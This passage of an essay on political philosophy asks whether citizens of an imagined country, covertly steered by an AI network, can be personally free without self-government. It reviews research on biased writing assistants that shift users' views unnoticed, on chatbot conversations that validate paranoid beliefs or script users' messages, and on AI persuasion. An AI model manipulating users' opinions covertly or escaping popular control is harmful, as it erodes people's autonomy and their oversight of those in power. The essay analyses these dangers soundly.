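Hayek's definition of liberty causes a further problem. He wrote that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to manipulate conditions so that she acts on their will instead of her own, and that free action must rest on "data which cannot be shaped at will by another". A network that chooses everyone's news can shape such data at will, on private matters as well as public ones. Hayek could reply that a coerced person, as he defines coercion, gives in to avoid a greater evil, and a contented citizen is not avoiding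 anything. But then he would have to call a person uncoerced even if someone else had arranged all the information behind her decisions. His examples support the possibility of personal freedom without collective self-government, but under such a network his definition allows it only if the network cannot manipulate private choices.

In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one key. Any of them could use the key to leave, but the door would then close for good on the other nine, and nobody tries. Cohen argued that each person is free to leave, on condition that the others do not use the same freedom, but that the group is collectively unfree because its members cannot all leave. He used the example to explain the position of the working class. Any one British worker might escape it by opening a shop, but there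 was no room for most workers to do so.

Soft dictatorship resembles Cohen's room in that the members have a freedom that the group lacks. The room also shows how sincere reports of freedom can mislead, because every occupant who says "I can leave" is right. But in the room, each person is free to do the same thing that the whole group cannot do. In the imagined country, each citizen can change her job, but the citizens together cannot change how the network operates, which no citizen of a democracy could do alone. Ten people would leave a room one at a time, while people govern jointly. And a nurse who takes up boatbuilding does not normally prevent anyone else from changing jobs, as the first person to leave the room prevents the others from leaving.

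Campaigning is a closer match. Any one citizen may campaign for an elected board, because the network can ignore her without risk. If the network intervenes once enough people campaign to threaten it, each person is free to campaign only while most others do not.

Cohen's example shows that each person can, without contradiction, be free while the group is not. It does not show what would stop the jailer from bolting the door later.

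### Political liberty as a guarantee

In *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, a lecture he gave in Paris in 1819, the Swiss-born French politician Benjamin Constant described ancient republics that were almost the reverse of soft dictatorship. Their citizens voted on war and put magistrates on trial, but the community controlled their private lives. In Sparta, he said, a musician could not add a string to his lyre without offending the magistrates. He said modern citizens are independent in private, but in public each is "sovereign only in appearance", because his influence disappears among that of millions. They also have little time for politics, because they have businesses to run and no slaves to do their work.

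Constant thought that the French revolutionaries had tried to impose ancient liberty on people who wanted the modern kind, with terrible results. His case for political liberty therefore starts from private liberty, which modern people value most and need political liberty to protect from those in power. He warned that people absorbed in private enjoyments give up their share of power too easily, and that rulers encourage this by offering to look after their happiness. He compared anyone who accepts this offer to a man who lives on the first floor and does not care whether the house stands on sand. He wanted nations to treat their representatives as rich men treat their stewards, watching them closely and dismissing them if they betray their trust. Cromartie (2022), in *Hobbes, Constant, and Berlin on Liberty*, points out that Berlin placed Constant on the negative side, although Constant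 also supported active citizenship.

This argument doesn't rule out the imagined country, but it gives a reason to expect trouble there. The citizens keep their private liberty because the network has had no reason to take it. If the network's interests changed, they would have no independent way to defend that liberty. They also can't monitor their stewards properly, because what they know about them comes through the network.

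Hong Kong gives some idea of the risk. In the last decades of British rule, its people had wide personal freedom under a governor they did not elect. Much of that freedom outlasted the handover to China in 1997. In 2020, Beijing imposed a national security law, and residents had no vote that could have prevented it. Newspapers closed afterward, and courts jailed opposition politicians. The parallel is imperfect because the governor answered to a parliament that voters in Britain elected.

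Political liberty is one of several possible protections for personal freedom, and it does not always work, since elected governments have also taken private liberties away. Constant himself thought that commerce restrained rulers, because people can hide their money or move it abroad and governments depend on credit. That restraint works only on a ruler who needs what his subjects own. Personal freedom can therefore last without political liberty, but only while the ruler's character, interests or needs happen to protect it.

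Constant also thought that human beings exist for self-development as well as happiness, and that political liberty is the most effective means to self-development. If he was right, citizens who do not govern themselves would lack that means even if they never lost their personal freedom.

### The kindly master

Constant treated private liberty as real until somebody takes it away. Republican theorists, who draw on the political thought of ancient Rome, think that a person is already unfree if somebody could interfere with him at will. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. They consider the slave unfree because he lives as he likes only with his master's permission.

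Hamilton uses Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Having options open is not enough for freedom if someone else can remove, obstruct or hide them with little effort or penalty.

Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire someone for political remarks but lets her speak as she likes at election time. He argues that she has latitude but not liberty. Such dependence does not always make a person unfree overall. Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in a particular society, such as associating with others, moving house and making contracts. He asks whether people are secure enough in these choices to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

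Applied to the imagined country, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is unfree if someone else can interfere at will in her basic liberties, whether or not they do so.
2. Interference includes manipulating how people understand their options and keeping options off the agenda.
3. Whoever runs the network can do these things to any citizen at will.
4. Therefore every citizen is unfree, in private life as well as in politics.

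The third premise is plausible if nobody effectively supervises the network. The citizens' contentment is no objection, because Pettit holds that people can be dominated without knowing it. Someone who learns only afterwards that another person could have interfered with her basic liberties was still unfree at the time. His rival Niko Kolodny objects to subordination rather than domination. On Pettit's reading of him, subordination exists only if people are aware of it, and only between individual human beings. Citizens who do not suspect the network would then not be its subordinates, so domination is the more useful concept for a hidden power.

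Pettit requires that a dominator know he has the means to interfere, because without that knowledge he is, strictly, unable to interfere. A ruler or firm that knowingly runs the network for its own ends therefore dominates the citizens. If the steering is a by-product of many systems and nobody is aware of it, there is no dominator, and what Halikias calls impersonal domination is not domination in Pettit's sense.

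AI systems are a harder case. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate anyone, though they accept that an algorithm can transmit the will of its creators. Their argument would apply less easily to an AI system that made plans and tracked its own influence.

Republicans do not object to all interference. An alcoholic, for example, may thank a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. Similarly, Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* that a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they share control equally over those in power. *Democratic control* (Pettit, 2013) adds that their influence must be individualized, unconditioned and efficacious, and must push the state in a direction they find acceptable. The citizens of the imagined country have equal votes and get their way on parks and pensions, but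 their influence is not unconditioned, because it works only where the network has no objection. It makes no difference if the network governs well. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit considers theories that base a state's legitimacy on its benefits or merits, which a competent and generous network might satisfy, and argues that only popular control protects individuals from domination.

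He has also suggested, as a rough test, asking whether people who dislike a decision could reasonably blame it on bad luck rather than a hostile will. Secret steering defeats this test in practice, because every failure of the elected board has an ordinary explanation and the citizens reasonably but wrongly blame bad luck.

### The probability of interference

Critics of non-domination say that nobody can achieve it, or that it reduces to something simpler. Lazar thinks that eliminating the possibility of domination is both impossible and undesirable. One reason to think it impossible is that, even if the citizens took over the network, a majority could use it against the rest. Pettit says that non-domination doesn't require complete insulation. Social norms, or the prospect of disgrace, may be enough to keep the powerful from using some of their powers. This weaker requirement makes non-domination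 attainable but brings Pettit closer to his critics, since a norm seems to protect people largely by making interference unlikely.

The alternative is to measure that likelihood directly. Lazar defines individual liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. Suppose a citizen makes a thousand important private choices in her life, and each carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance that the network interferes. The chance that it interferes at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If the chance per choice is one in 100,000, the lifetime chance is about 1 per cent. On the probabilistic view, she is much freer in the second case, and almost as free as someone over whom nobody has such a power. On Pettit's view, the network dominates her in both cases, because it could interfere whenever it chose.

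Pettit's best-known reply, from a 2011 article on Berlin, is that a slave can make interference less likely by flattering his master, and it would be odd if he could free himself that way. Defenders of negative liberty answer that a slave who must flatter has lost the option of acting without flattering, which is itself a loss of liberty.

This exchange is mostly about people who know of the power over them and adjust to it. Hamilton gives the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements don't spoil the surprise. Citizens who don't know of the network's power flatter nobody and take no precautions, so in their case the dispute is about whether an unused power makes a person unfree or only puts her freedom at risk. The probabilistic view better explains why a slave should prefer a steady master to a capricious one, and Pettit's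 view explains why the slave still has a complaint against the steady one.

### Authors of the law

Rousseau connected personal freedom and self-government more closely than any of these writers. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he argued that a free person obeys only his own will. People who live together need laws, and anyone who lives under others' laws obeys those others. So people can be free together only if the law expresses a will that each of them shares. He called this the general will and distinguished it from the will of all, which is the sum of what people want for themselves. The general will aims at the common good, and its laws apply to everyone. By this standard, he thought the English were free only while electing members of Parliament.

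If "personal freedom" has this meaning, the scenario contradicts itself. One detail is still a difficulty for Rousseau, who thought the general will would emerge if well-informed citizens voted without communicating among themselves, because no factions could form. In one decade, the supporters of the elected board nearly meet that condition, since they hardly know of one another. But their assistants select what these supporters know, and a network that advises nearly everybody has much the same effect as one enormous faction.

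Rousseau also accepted that a people can be mistaken about its own good, in which case its votes do not express the general will. This fits a people steered by manipulation, but the same argument can be used by anyone who claims to know the general will better than the voters do. Constant wrote that Rousseau, out of a pure love of liberty, had supplied "deadly pretexts for more than one kind of tyranny".

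Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, identifies four ways AI erodes the general will: public debate moves onto private platforms, people's practices become more individual, personal and collective will weaken, and technological despotism becomes a risk. He recommends public education and media coverage of AI issues, platforms for public participation, and a renewed social contract in which the public takes part in choices about AI. These remedies require a public that can still form a common will, so they are more useful for preventing soft dictatorship than for ending it. In the imagined country, people would discuss the new contract with help from their assistants. *Political AI and the General Will of Rousseau* is more hopeful, and considers using AI to gather public opinion for lawmaking. How much this would help depends on whether the system that collects the opinions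 has also shaped them.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted to keep freedom tied to lawmaking without sacrificing private rights. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he argued that private autonomy, which lets people pursue their own aims, and public autonomy, which lets them make law together, presuppose each other. People without secure private rights are not independent enough to speak and vote as they think. Someone also has to decide what equal rights mean in practice and which differences between people matter. If the people affected take no part in this, the law is likely to fit someone else's idea of their lives. His example was laws protecting women at work, which could make it harder for them to find jobs.

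A despot could copy the list of rights from a liberal constitution, so this argument does not show that wide personal latitude requires democracy. It concerns what makes rights legitimate and what makes their holders autonomous. Someone who shares Hayek's idea of liberty can accept the latitude without legitimacy or autonomy in this sense.

Habermas's argument is stronger when applied to the assistants. They draft people's letters and advise them at home, so the rules for supervising the assistants are partly rules about private life. The citizens have a say over parks and pensions but no effective say over those rules, so their lack of public autonomy also makes their private autonomy incomplete.

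### Carrying out aims with other people

People cannot achieve some aims alone, even when no one interferes. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel based his *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (1821) partly on this idea, arguing that freedom becomes real in institutions such as the family, the market and the state. Axel Honneth, who followed Habermas in the Frankfurt school of social theory, developed the idea in *Freedom's Right* (2011) and called it social freedom.

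Someone who wants a friend, for example, needs another person who wants their friendship in return, and each one's aim helps the other's along. Institutions let people with matching aims find and rely on one another on a larger scale. Honneth discussed personal relationships, the market economy and democratic public life. To form a common will in public life, citizens need media that inform them and a state that acts on their conclusions. Honneth argued that a person with such aims is free with respect to them only if the institutions exist and work.

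This gives the most exact sense to the idea of people who feel free but cannot make their freedom real in society. The imagined citizens may have full social freedom in love and friendship, but they lack it in public life, in different ways at different times. In the decade when each supporter of the board thought himself a crank, the supporters had matching aims but no way to find that out. By the time parliament passed its law, they had found one another and formed a common will, but the agency did not carry it out. The decade when most people found the board dull is harder for Honneth, because people who have no aim are not failing to realise one. To find a loss there, one has to ask how they became bored.

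Social freedom also depends on what other people want. Someone whose cause attracts no supporters is unpopular, which is different from being unfree. The theory therefore needs a way to distinguish a real lack of partners from an arrangement that keeps partners apart. It also does not automatically favour democracy. Hegel supported a constitutional monarchy without universal suffrage and thought that people could be at home in it. The citizens of the imagined country feel at home too. A Hegelian can reply that their institutions must also deserve that feeling, but then someone has to judge whether they do, and Marcuse did not have a good answer about who should judge.

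### Separate values

Lazar avoids much of this dispute by treating individual liberty, relational equality and collective self-determination as separate values instead of counting them all as freedom, and he criticises republicans for conflating them. Relational equality exists when people recognise one another as moral equals and their institutions support this. If A has power over B, B risks wrongful interference and the two stand in a hierarchy. If A has power over B, C and D, the four do not collectively govern themselves, at least until something such as democratic authorisation puts A under their control.

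Lazar sees democratic institutions as a means to individual liberty, but as part of what relational equality and collective self-determination consist in. A kindly network could therefore, in principle, protect individual liberty in some other way, but it could not supply the other two values by treating people well. Lazar adds that people do not have equal relations with others if they cannot tell whether those others are treating them as equals, which counts heavily against a hidden power.

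Lazar's approach lets us say what the imagined citizens lack without calling contented people unfree. Pettit's single idea, however, has the advantage of explaining why the losses tend to occur together. Lazar can answer that one-sided power causes them all, and he does think that, in the world as it is, only democratic institutions will realise all three values. The citizens might not keep their individual liberty on Lazar's account either, because he counts wrongful interference against it and manipulation is usually wrongful. They keep it only in matters where the network does not manipulate them and is unlikely to start.

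### Where the scenario holds together

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the network can influence private choices and whether anyone knowingly controls it. The table lists the verdict on the scenario under each meaning of "personal freedom".

| Meaning of personal freedom | Verdict on the scenario | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody prevents a person from acting | Possible | Manipulation leaves her options open |
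| Nobody interferes, and manipulation counts as interference | Possible | The steering must stay out of private choices |
| Wrongful interference is absent and improbable | Possible | The network must be unlikely to interfere in private life |
| Nobody can shape at will the information on which a person acts | Contradictory | The network selects almost everyone's news |
| Private liberty is secure | Possible but unstable | It lasts only while the ruler's character, interests or needs protect it |
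| Nobody has the power to interfere at will | Contradictory if someone knowingly steers | Without a knowing agent there is no domination |
| A person obeys only laws that express a will she shares | Contradictory | The citizens do not control the laws that matter to the network |
| A person helps to decide what her private rights mean | Contradictory where the assistants are concerned | The citizens have no effective say over the rules for them |
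| A person can carry out her aims with others through institutions | Possible in personal relationships, contradictory in public life | Supporters of the board cannot find one another or get their decision carried out |

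## Why people can feel free while being steered

Most citizens of the imagined country sincerely tell pollsters that they are free. How much their answers prove depends on how they judge whether they are free.

The nurse who gave up nursing to build boats feels free because she could have stayed, nobody got in her way, and her reasons seem good and seem her own. People usually notice when one of these conditions is missing. A worker with only one possible employer feels trapped, and a man whose government refuses him a passport feels blocked. A smoker who wants to quit feels driven by a craving he would rather not have.

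Covert influence can leave all of these signs in place. Suppose the nurse's assistant had spent a year showing her cheerful articles about boatyards. Both jobs would still have been open to her, nobody would have stopped her, and she could have explained her decision fluently. She might have noticed the influence if the new wish had clashed with her other wishes, but a competent manipulator would avoid that.

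A loss of collective power is even harder to feel. In a country of thirty million, one vote almost never decides a national election, even when the public is fully in control. A voter in a healthy democracy and a voter in a soft dictatorship both pick a party and see that the result would have been the same without them. The two systems differ in what would have happened if millions of other people had voted differently, which neither voter experiences.

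People's sense of freedom seems to respond to constraints they can see. Gallup found that American women's satisfaction with their freedom dropped sharply between 2021 and 2022. Its 2022 interviews coincided with the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion. By 2024, 66 per cent of women were satisfied, compared with 77 per cent of men. One would expect satisfaction to fall when a court openly takes away a protected choice, though the timing does not prove that the ruling caused the drop.

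### What people tell pollsters

Two large surveys ask people about their sense of freedom. The Gallup World Poll asks whether they are satisfied or dissatisfied "with your freedom to choose what you do with your life". The World Values Survey tells respondents that some people feel they have completely free choice and control over their lives, while others feel that what they do has no real effect on what happens to them. It then asks respondents to rate their own freedom of choice and control from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal).

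Neither question mentions governments, laws or elections. The World Values Survey item is a little closer to exercised freedom because it is about whether people's actions make a difference, but it covers only their own lives. Someone could correctly answer 10 under a government she had no way to influence.

According to Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life*, a median of 82 per cent of adults across 138 countries were satisfied with their freedom in 2025, up from 71 per cent two decades earlier. Over the same period Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, recorded a steady decline in freedom around the world. The two measures are loosely related, and the Nordic countries do well on both. But more than 90 per cent of people in Cambodia, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain said they were satisfied. Freedom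 House classes all four as "Not Free" and gave each fewer than 25 points out of 100 in its 2025 edition. In Greece, which it classes as "Free", 48 per cent were satisfied, one of the lowest levels in the world.

One explanation for the high figures is fear. Gallup accepts that people in highly restricted countries may feel pressure to say they are satisfied. *Not much of a free world. But at least optimistic*, from Gallup International, a separate polling organisation, remarks that people are sometimes most likely to say they are free where they are least free. Outsiders have also mistaken unhappy people for contented ones. Northerners often remarked on how happy the slaves of the American South looked as they worked and sang in the fields, but Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy (quoted in Krook, 2025, *When Autonomy Breaks*).

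Fear is a poor explanation for the worldwide rise, though it probably inflates the figure in Bahrain, where the government has imprisoned many of its critics. The largest gains came in 29 countries with a communist past, where the median rose from 49 per cent in 2009 to 82 per cent in 2025. These include Estonia and Poland, where people had little reason to fear a pollster in either year.

Low expectations are harder to rule out, because people judge their satisfaction against what they consider normal. Someone who never expected to choose her government may not miss having that choice. Rising expectations might also explain part of the decline in satisfaction in rich democracies. If a survey measures only satisfaction, researchers can't tell whether a high score reflects better conditions or lower expectations.

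The third possibility is that people are satisfied because their personal freedom has grown. Vietnam remains a one-party state, but since the market reforms of 1986 its people have found it much easier to start a business, change jobs or move to a city. Older Cambodians remember the Khmer Rouge, who told people where to work, whom to marry and when to eat. Most residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and many moved there for better pay. Gallup finds that satisfaction with freedom is closely correlated with how people feel about their household finances. If these gains explain the answers, the respondents are correctly describing their own lives.

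The surveys therefore give some support to the idea that people can be content with their personal freedom while having little political power. The four governments are not examples of soft dictatorship, because they all rely on police and prisons, and many of their subjects know that they cannot vote their rulers out. Detecting covert influence requires experiments rather than surveys, because experimenters know what they did to people and can compare it with what people noticed.

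### Defending opinions one never gave

Choice blindness is failing to notice that one has received something other than what one chose. Psychologists at Lund University tested voters for it during the 2010 Swedish general election and reported the study in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013). They asked volunteers in Malmö and Lund to mark on a line how firmly they supported the left-wing or the right-wing coalition, and then to rate their agreement with twelve statements on issues that divided the two sides, such as petrol tax and unemployment benefit.

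While a volunteer filled in the form, the experimenter secretly filled in another with answers that favoured the opposite side. When he took the form back, he stuck the false answers over the real ones. He then asked the volunteer to explain several of the answers, tallied them with her to see which coalition they favoured, and asked again how she meant to vote.

The experimenters altered about seven of the twelve answers given by each of 113 people. Participants corrected only 22 per cent of the altered answers they had to explain, and 47 per cent of participants corrected none. Those who made corrections thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick. In the end, 92 per cent accepted a total that put them in the wrong political camp. People who described themselves as politically engaged, or certain of their views, were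 no better at spotting the changes.

Many of the volunteers gave knowledgeable and coherent arguments for positions they had rejected a few minutes earlier. They endorsed their reasons, but those reasons came after the answers. People's feeling that they have good reasons for an opinion is therefore weak evidence of how they came to hold it.

The effect on voting is less certain. Hall and colleagues report that 48 per cent of the group were open to changing sides, whereas polls suggested at most 10 per cent were. But the 48 per cent includes about 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after the experiment. Ten per cent switched sides, and 19 per cent went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. Voting intentions hardly changed in a control group of 47 people, whose answers the experimenters left alone. The volunteers were mostly young, and nobody checked how they voted.

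In Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that secretly altering participants' answers did not change their voting intentions. Participants were less confident in the altered answers even when they did not notice the alteration, which suggests that people sometimes retain a faint sense that something is wrong. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily". People seem to miss the alteration more reliably than they change their vote because of it.

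### Writing with a biased assistant

The Swedish experimenters gave people a false record of their own opinions. Anyone trying to steer people would have to change the opinions themselves, and software that helps people write may be able to do that.

In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested the next words, which the researchers had instructed to take one side. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*).

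In March 2026, a team including Mor Naaman, who also worked on the 2023 experiment, published a larger study of more than 2,500 participants, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that participants moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The researchers tried warning people before they wrote and telling them afterwards that the AI had been biased, but Scientific American reports that neither reduced the effect and that participants tended not to notice their views had changed.

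In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated how people could miss that they were being steered. They interviewed 19 people immediately after a session with a biased writing assistant, replaying the session step by step. Suggestions appeared when writers paused for a second or two, which is when they would normally work out what to say next. Instead, they read the suggestion and considered whether they agreed with it. If it didn't contradict their views, they often kept it and built on it. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

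These writers felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One admitted drifting from a neutral position but was untroubled, saying, "I have my free will, I hope." The writers were right that they could refuse, but the assistant influenced them mostly through which ideas came up first, and rejecting a suggestion does not bring back the idea it displaced. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that a topic was much more likely to appear in the final essay if the assistant had made suggestions about it, even after accounting for text that writers had copied directly.

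Some people did notice. One participant saw how positive the suggestions were and decided not to use them, and another typed fast so that none would appear.

In all these experiments, the researchers had deliberately biased the assistant. Earlier findings on whether writers pick up bias from assistants are mixed, according to *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in students' writing. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a chatbot can shift people's stated political attitudes when instructed to argue for a side. Any such effect from ordinary use was too small for that study to detect. So there is fairly good evidence that someone who controlled an assistant could use it to shift opinions unnoticed, at least briefly, but little evidence that today's assistants do so by accident. People may even enjoy the process. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024),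 many participants, including many whose political leanings had changed, wanted to keep discussing politics with a chatbot after the experiment.

### Conversations that people rate highly

Outside experiments, people choose for themselves what to discuss with a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper treats a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

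A transcript rarely shows what someone's real values are, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user, and had another AI model rate this. In one severe pattern, the chatbot confirmed users' beliefs that the people around them were conspiring against them. In another, it told users that their partners were abusive and that they should leave. In a third, it wrote users' messages to romantic interests word for word and told them when to send them.

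Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in between one in 1,300 and one in 6,000 conversations, depending on the type, and mild cases in about one in 50 to one in 70. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

Users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers compared these ratings, which come from a separate sample, with the average for all rated conversations.

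| What the conversation could distort | Frequency of severe potential | Ratings when the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings when there were signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Regret explains much of the last column. People who had sent the chatbot's messages to partners or relatives wrote afterwards "it wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their intuition. Something had usually gone visibly wrong, such as a quarrel or a rejection. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them and still approved of the conversations. Political steering would more often resemble the false-belief cases, because a citizen with a mistaken opinion about an elected board suffers no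 quarrel or rejection that would make her reconsider. Her approval of her assistant would therefore be very weak evidence of how it had affected her judgement.

The study is not evidence of manipulation. Anthropic stresses that users asked for these answers, with questions such as "what should I do?", and gave up their own judgement voluntarily. The researchers saw only single conversations with one company's product, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why.

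Sharma and colleagues also distinguish disempowerment from living in a world that does not match one's values. Someone who values lasting friendships may see her situation clearly and act on her values, yet still have few friends because the people around her have other priorities. By the same reasoning, a citizen could form accurate beliefs, judge for herself and act accordingly, yet have no influence over how her country works. Even a perfect measure of individual empowerment would not distinguish her from a citizen who does have influence.

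### Wants that shrink to fit

A steering power may not need to argue people out of wanting something, because people can unconsciously adjust their preferences to what they can get. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster analysed these "adaptive preferences" in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished the fox from the Stoic, who deliberately trains himself to want only what is available and knows why he is doing so. The fox sincerely believes that he dislikes the grapes.

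Elster suggested two ways to tell an adaptive preference from an ordinary one. First, if someone is free to have a thing or do without it, her wish to do without it cannot result from having no choice. Second, an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the option becomes available, while a person who rejected the option after trying it will usually keep rejecting it.

In one decade, most people in the imagined country found the elected board dull. The network might have caused this by working on their opinions, or it might only have made the idea fail repeatedly until people lost interest by themselves, which would take much less skill. The second method carries some risk, because people adapt only to what they sense they cannot have, and sensing this may lead them to ask why. Elster also criticised writers who assume that rulers must have produced their subjects' resignation because they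 benefit from it. The boredom is therefore not proof of steering. His test of reversal would help to settle the matter, but only if the board became a real possibility, which the network never allows.

Isaiah Berlin thought that losing a desire in this way does not make anyone freer. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he compared it to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off. A man who trained himself to want nothing that requires the leg would not feel its absence. But the same lecture described freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person desires, which would make a contented slave free. Berlin corrected this in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), where he measured freedom by how many doors are open to a person, and how widely, whether or not she wants to go through them.

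The citizens feel freer in the decade when the board bores them than in the decade when they want it and cannot get it, but by this standard they are no freer. A satisfaction survey has the same weakness as the definition Berlin abandoned, because its score rises whether people gain options or stop wanting the ones they lack.

A smoker who loses his craving seems freer afterwards, although he has no more options than before, so Berlin's account of freedom as open options does not explain every case. The smoker wanted to lose the craving, and he knows how he lost it. To explain why that matters, a theory has to include how a person's wants formed and changed.

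### Learning where a want came from

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed a test for whether a desire is a person's own. It is hers if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to that process. She must also be able to reflect on the matter rationally and without deceiving herself, and nothing must be interfering with her reflection. In later work, he asked whether learning the desire's history would alienate her from it so much that she would want to disown it.

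Suppose a citizen learns that the network had her assistant tell her a story about a corrupt board every time she mentioned the idea, to make her lose interest. If she would disown her boredom on learning this, it was never fully hers, even though every story was true. The boredom passes the test if she would still think the stories were worth hearing. The chatbot users who wrote "it wasn't me" came close to applying this test to their own actions.

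Participants in the 2026 writing experiment kept their shifted opinions after the researchers told them about the bias, so disowning an influence may be easier than undoing it. This does not refute Christman, since a person can resent how she acquired an opinion and still be unable to give it up. Many participants had also thought the suggestions were balanced, and may have assumed that the warning applied to other people. But the result suggests that a general announcement about the network would not restore the citizens' old opinions.

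A more serious difficulty is that a power able to shape people's wants might also shape how they would react to learning that it had done so. An assistant could teach its user over many years that everyone needs guidance and that only cranks care where their opinions come from. She would then endorse whatever it had done to her. Christman excludes such cases by requiring that her reflection be free of interference, but checking whether it is free is as hard for an observer as the original problem.

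A common objection to the whole approach is that other people shape all our preferences. Nobody chooses their first language or their parents' religion, and schools, friends and advertisers influence everyone. If a preference had to be free of outside influence to count as one's own, nobody would have preferences of their own. B. F. Skinner used a version of this argument to defend deliberate control.

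Christman's test avoids the objection because it allows wants to have causes. A woman who learns that she loves football because her father did will probably be pleased, but one who learns that a betting company secretly cultivated her enthusiasm probably won't be. Someone else caused the preference in both cases, but only the second woman has reason to disown it. Ordinary influences such as parents, teachers, friends and rival parties also compete, so a person can use what one tells her to examine what another wants her to believe. A network that advises nearly everyone has few competitors and can influence what people hear from them.

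The difference is still one of degree, as the objection claims. Someone who grew up in a closed religious community may endorse her upbringing largely because of that upbringing. Commercial and political advertising in existing democracies would sometimes fail Christman's test too, and an ordinary voter who knew the full history of her political opinions might well disown a few of them. Her neighbours would usually disown different ones, whereas in the imagined country millions of people would disown the same opinion, the one that keeps the network in power.

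## How influence on individuals decides collective outcomes

A steering power can change what a country decides without changing most people's minds. How much influence it needs depends on how far it can shift each person's judgement, how many people it reaches, and how the country turns those judgements into decisions. Researchers have measured the effect on individuals in experiments. The rest of the analysis is largely arithmetic and voting theory, most of which predates chatbots.

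### How far a conversation moves one person

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

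The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did, and every group of human persuaders did worse.

| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with the control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

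The debaters had a good chance to win. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

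The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, it also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the study, the groups that made more claims persuaded more, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as closely as accurate ones. Because the limits changed several things at once, the result does not prove that the claims themselves caused the AI's lead. It does suggest that the lead came from quantity rather than special insight into people's minds.

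*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) measured whether people said they supported a policy at all, which is closer to a vote. Four chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found older chatbots no more persuasive than such advertisements, so newer models seem to have become more persuasive than the advertisements. The 2026 comparison doesn't adjust for length, since the advertisement lasted a minute at most and a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words.

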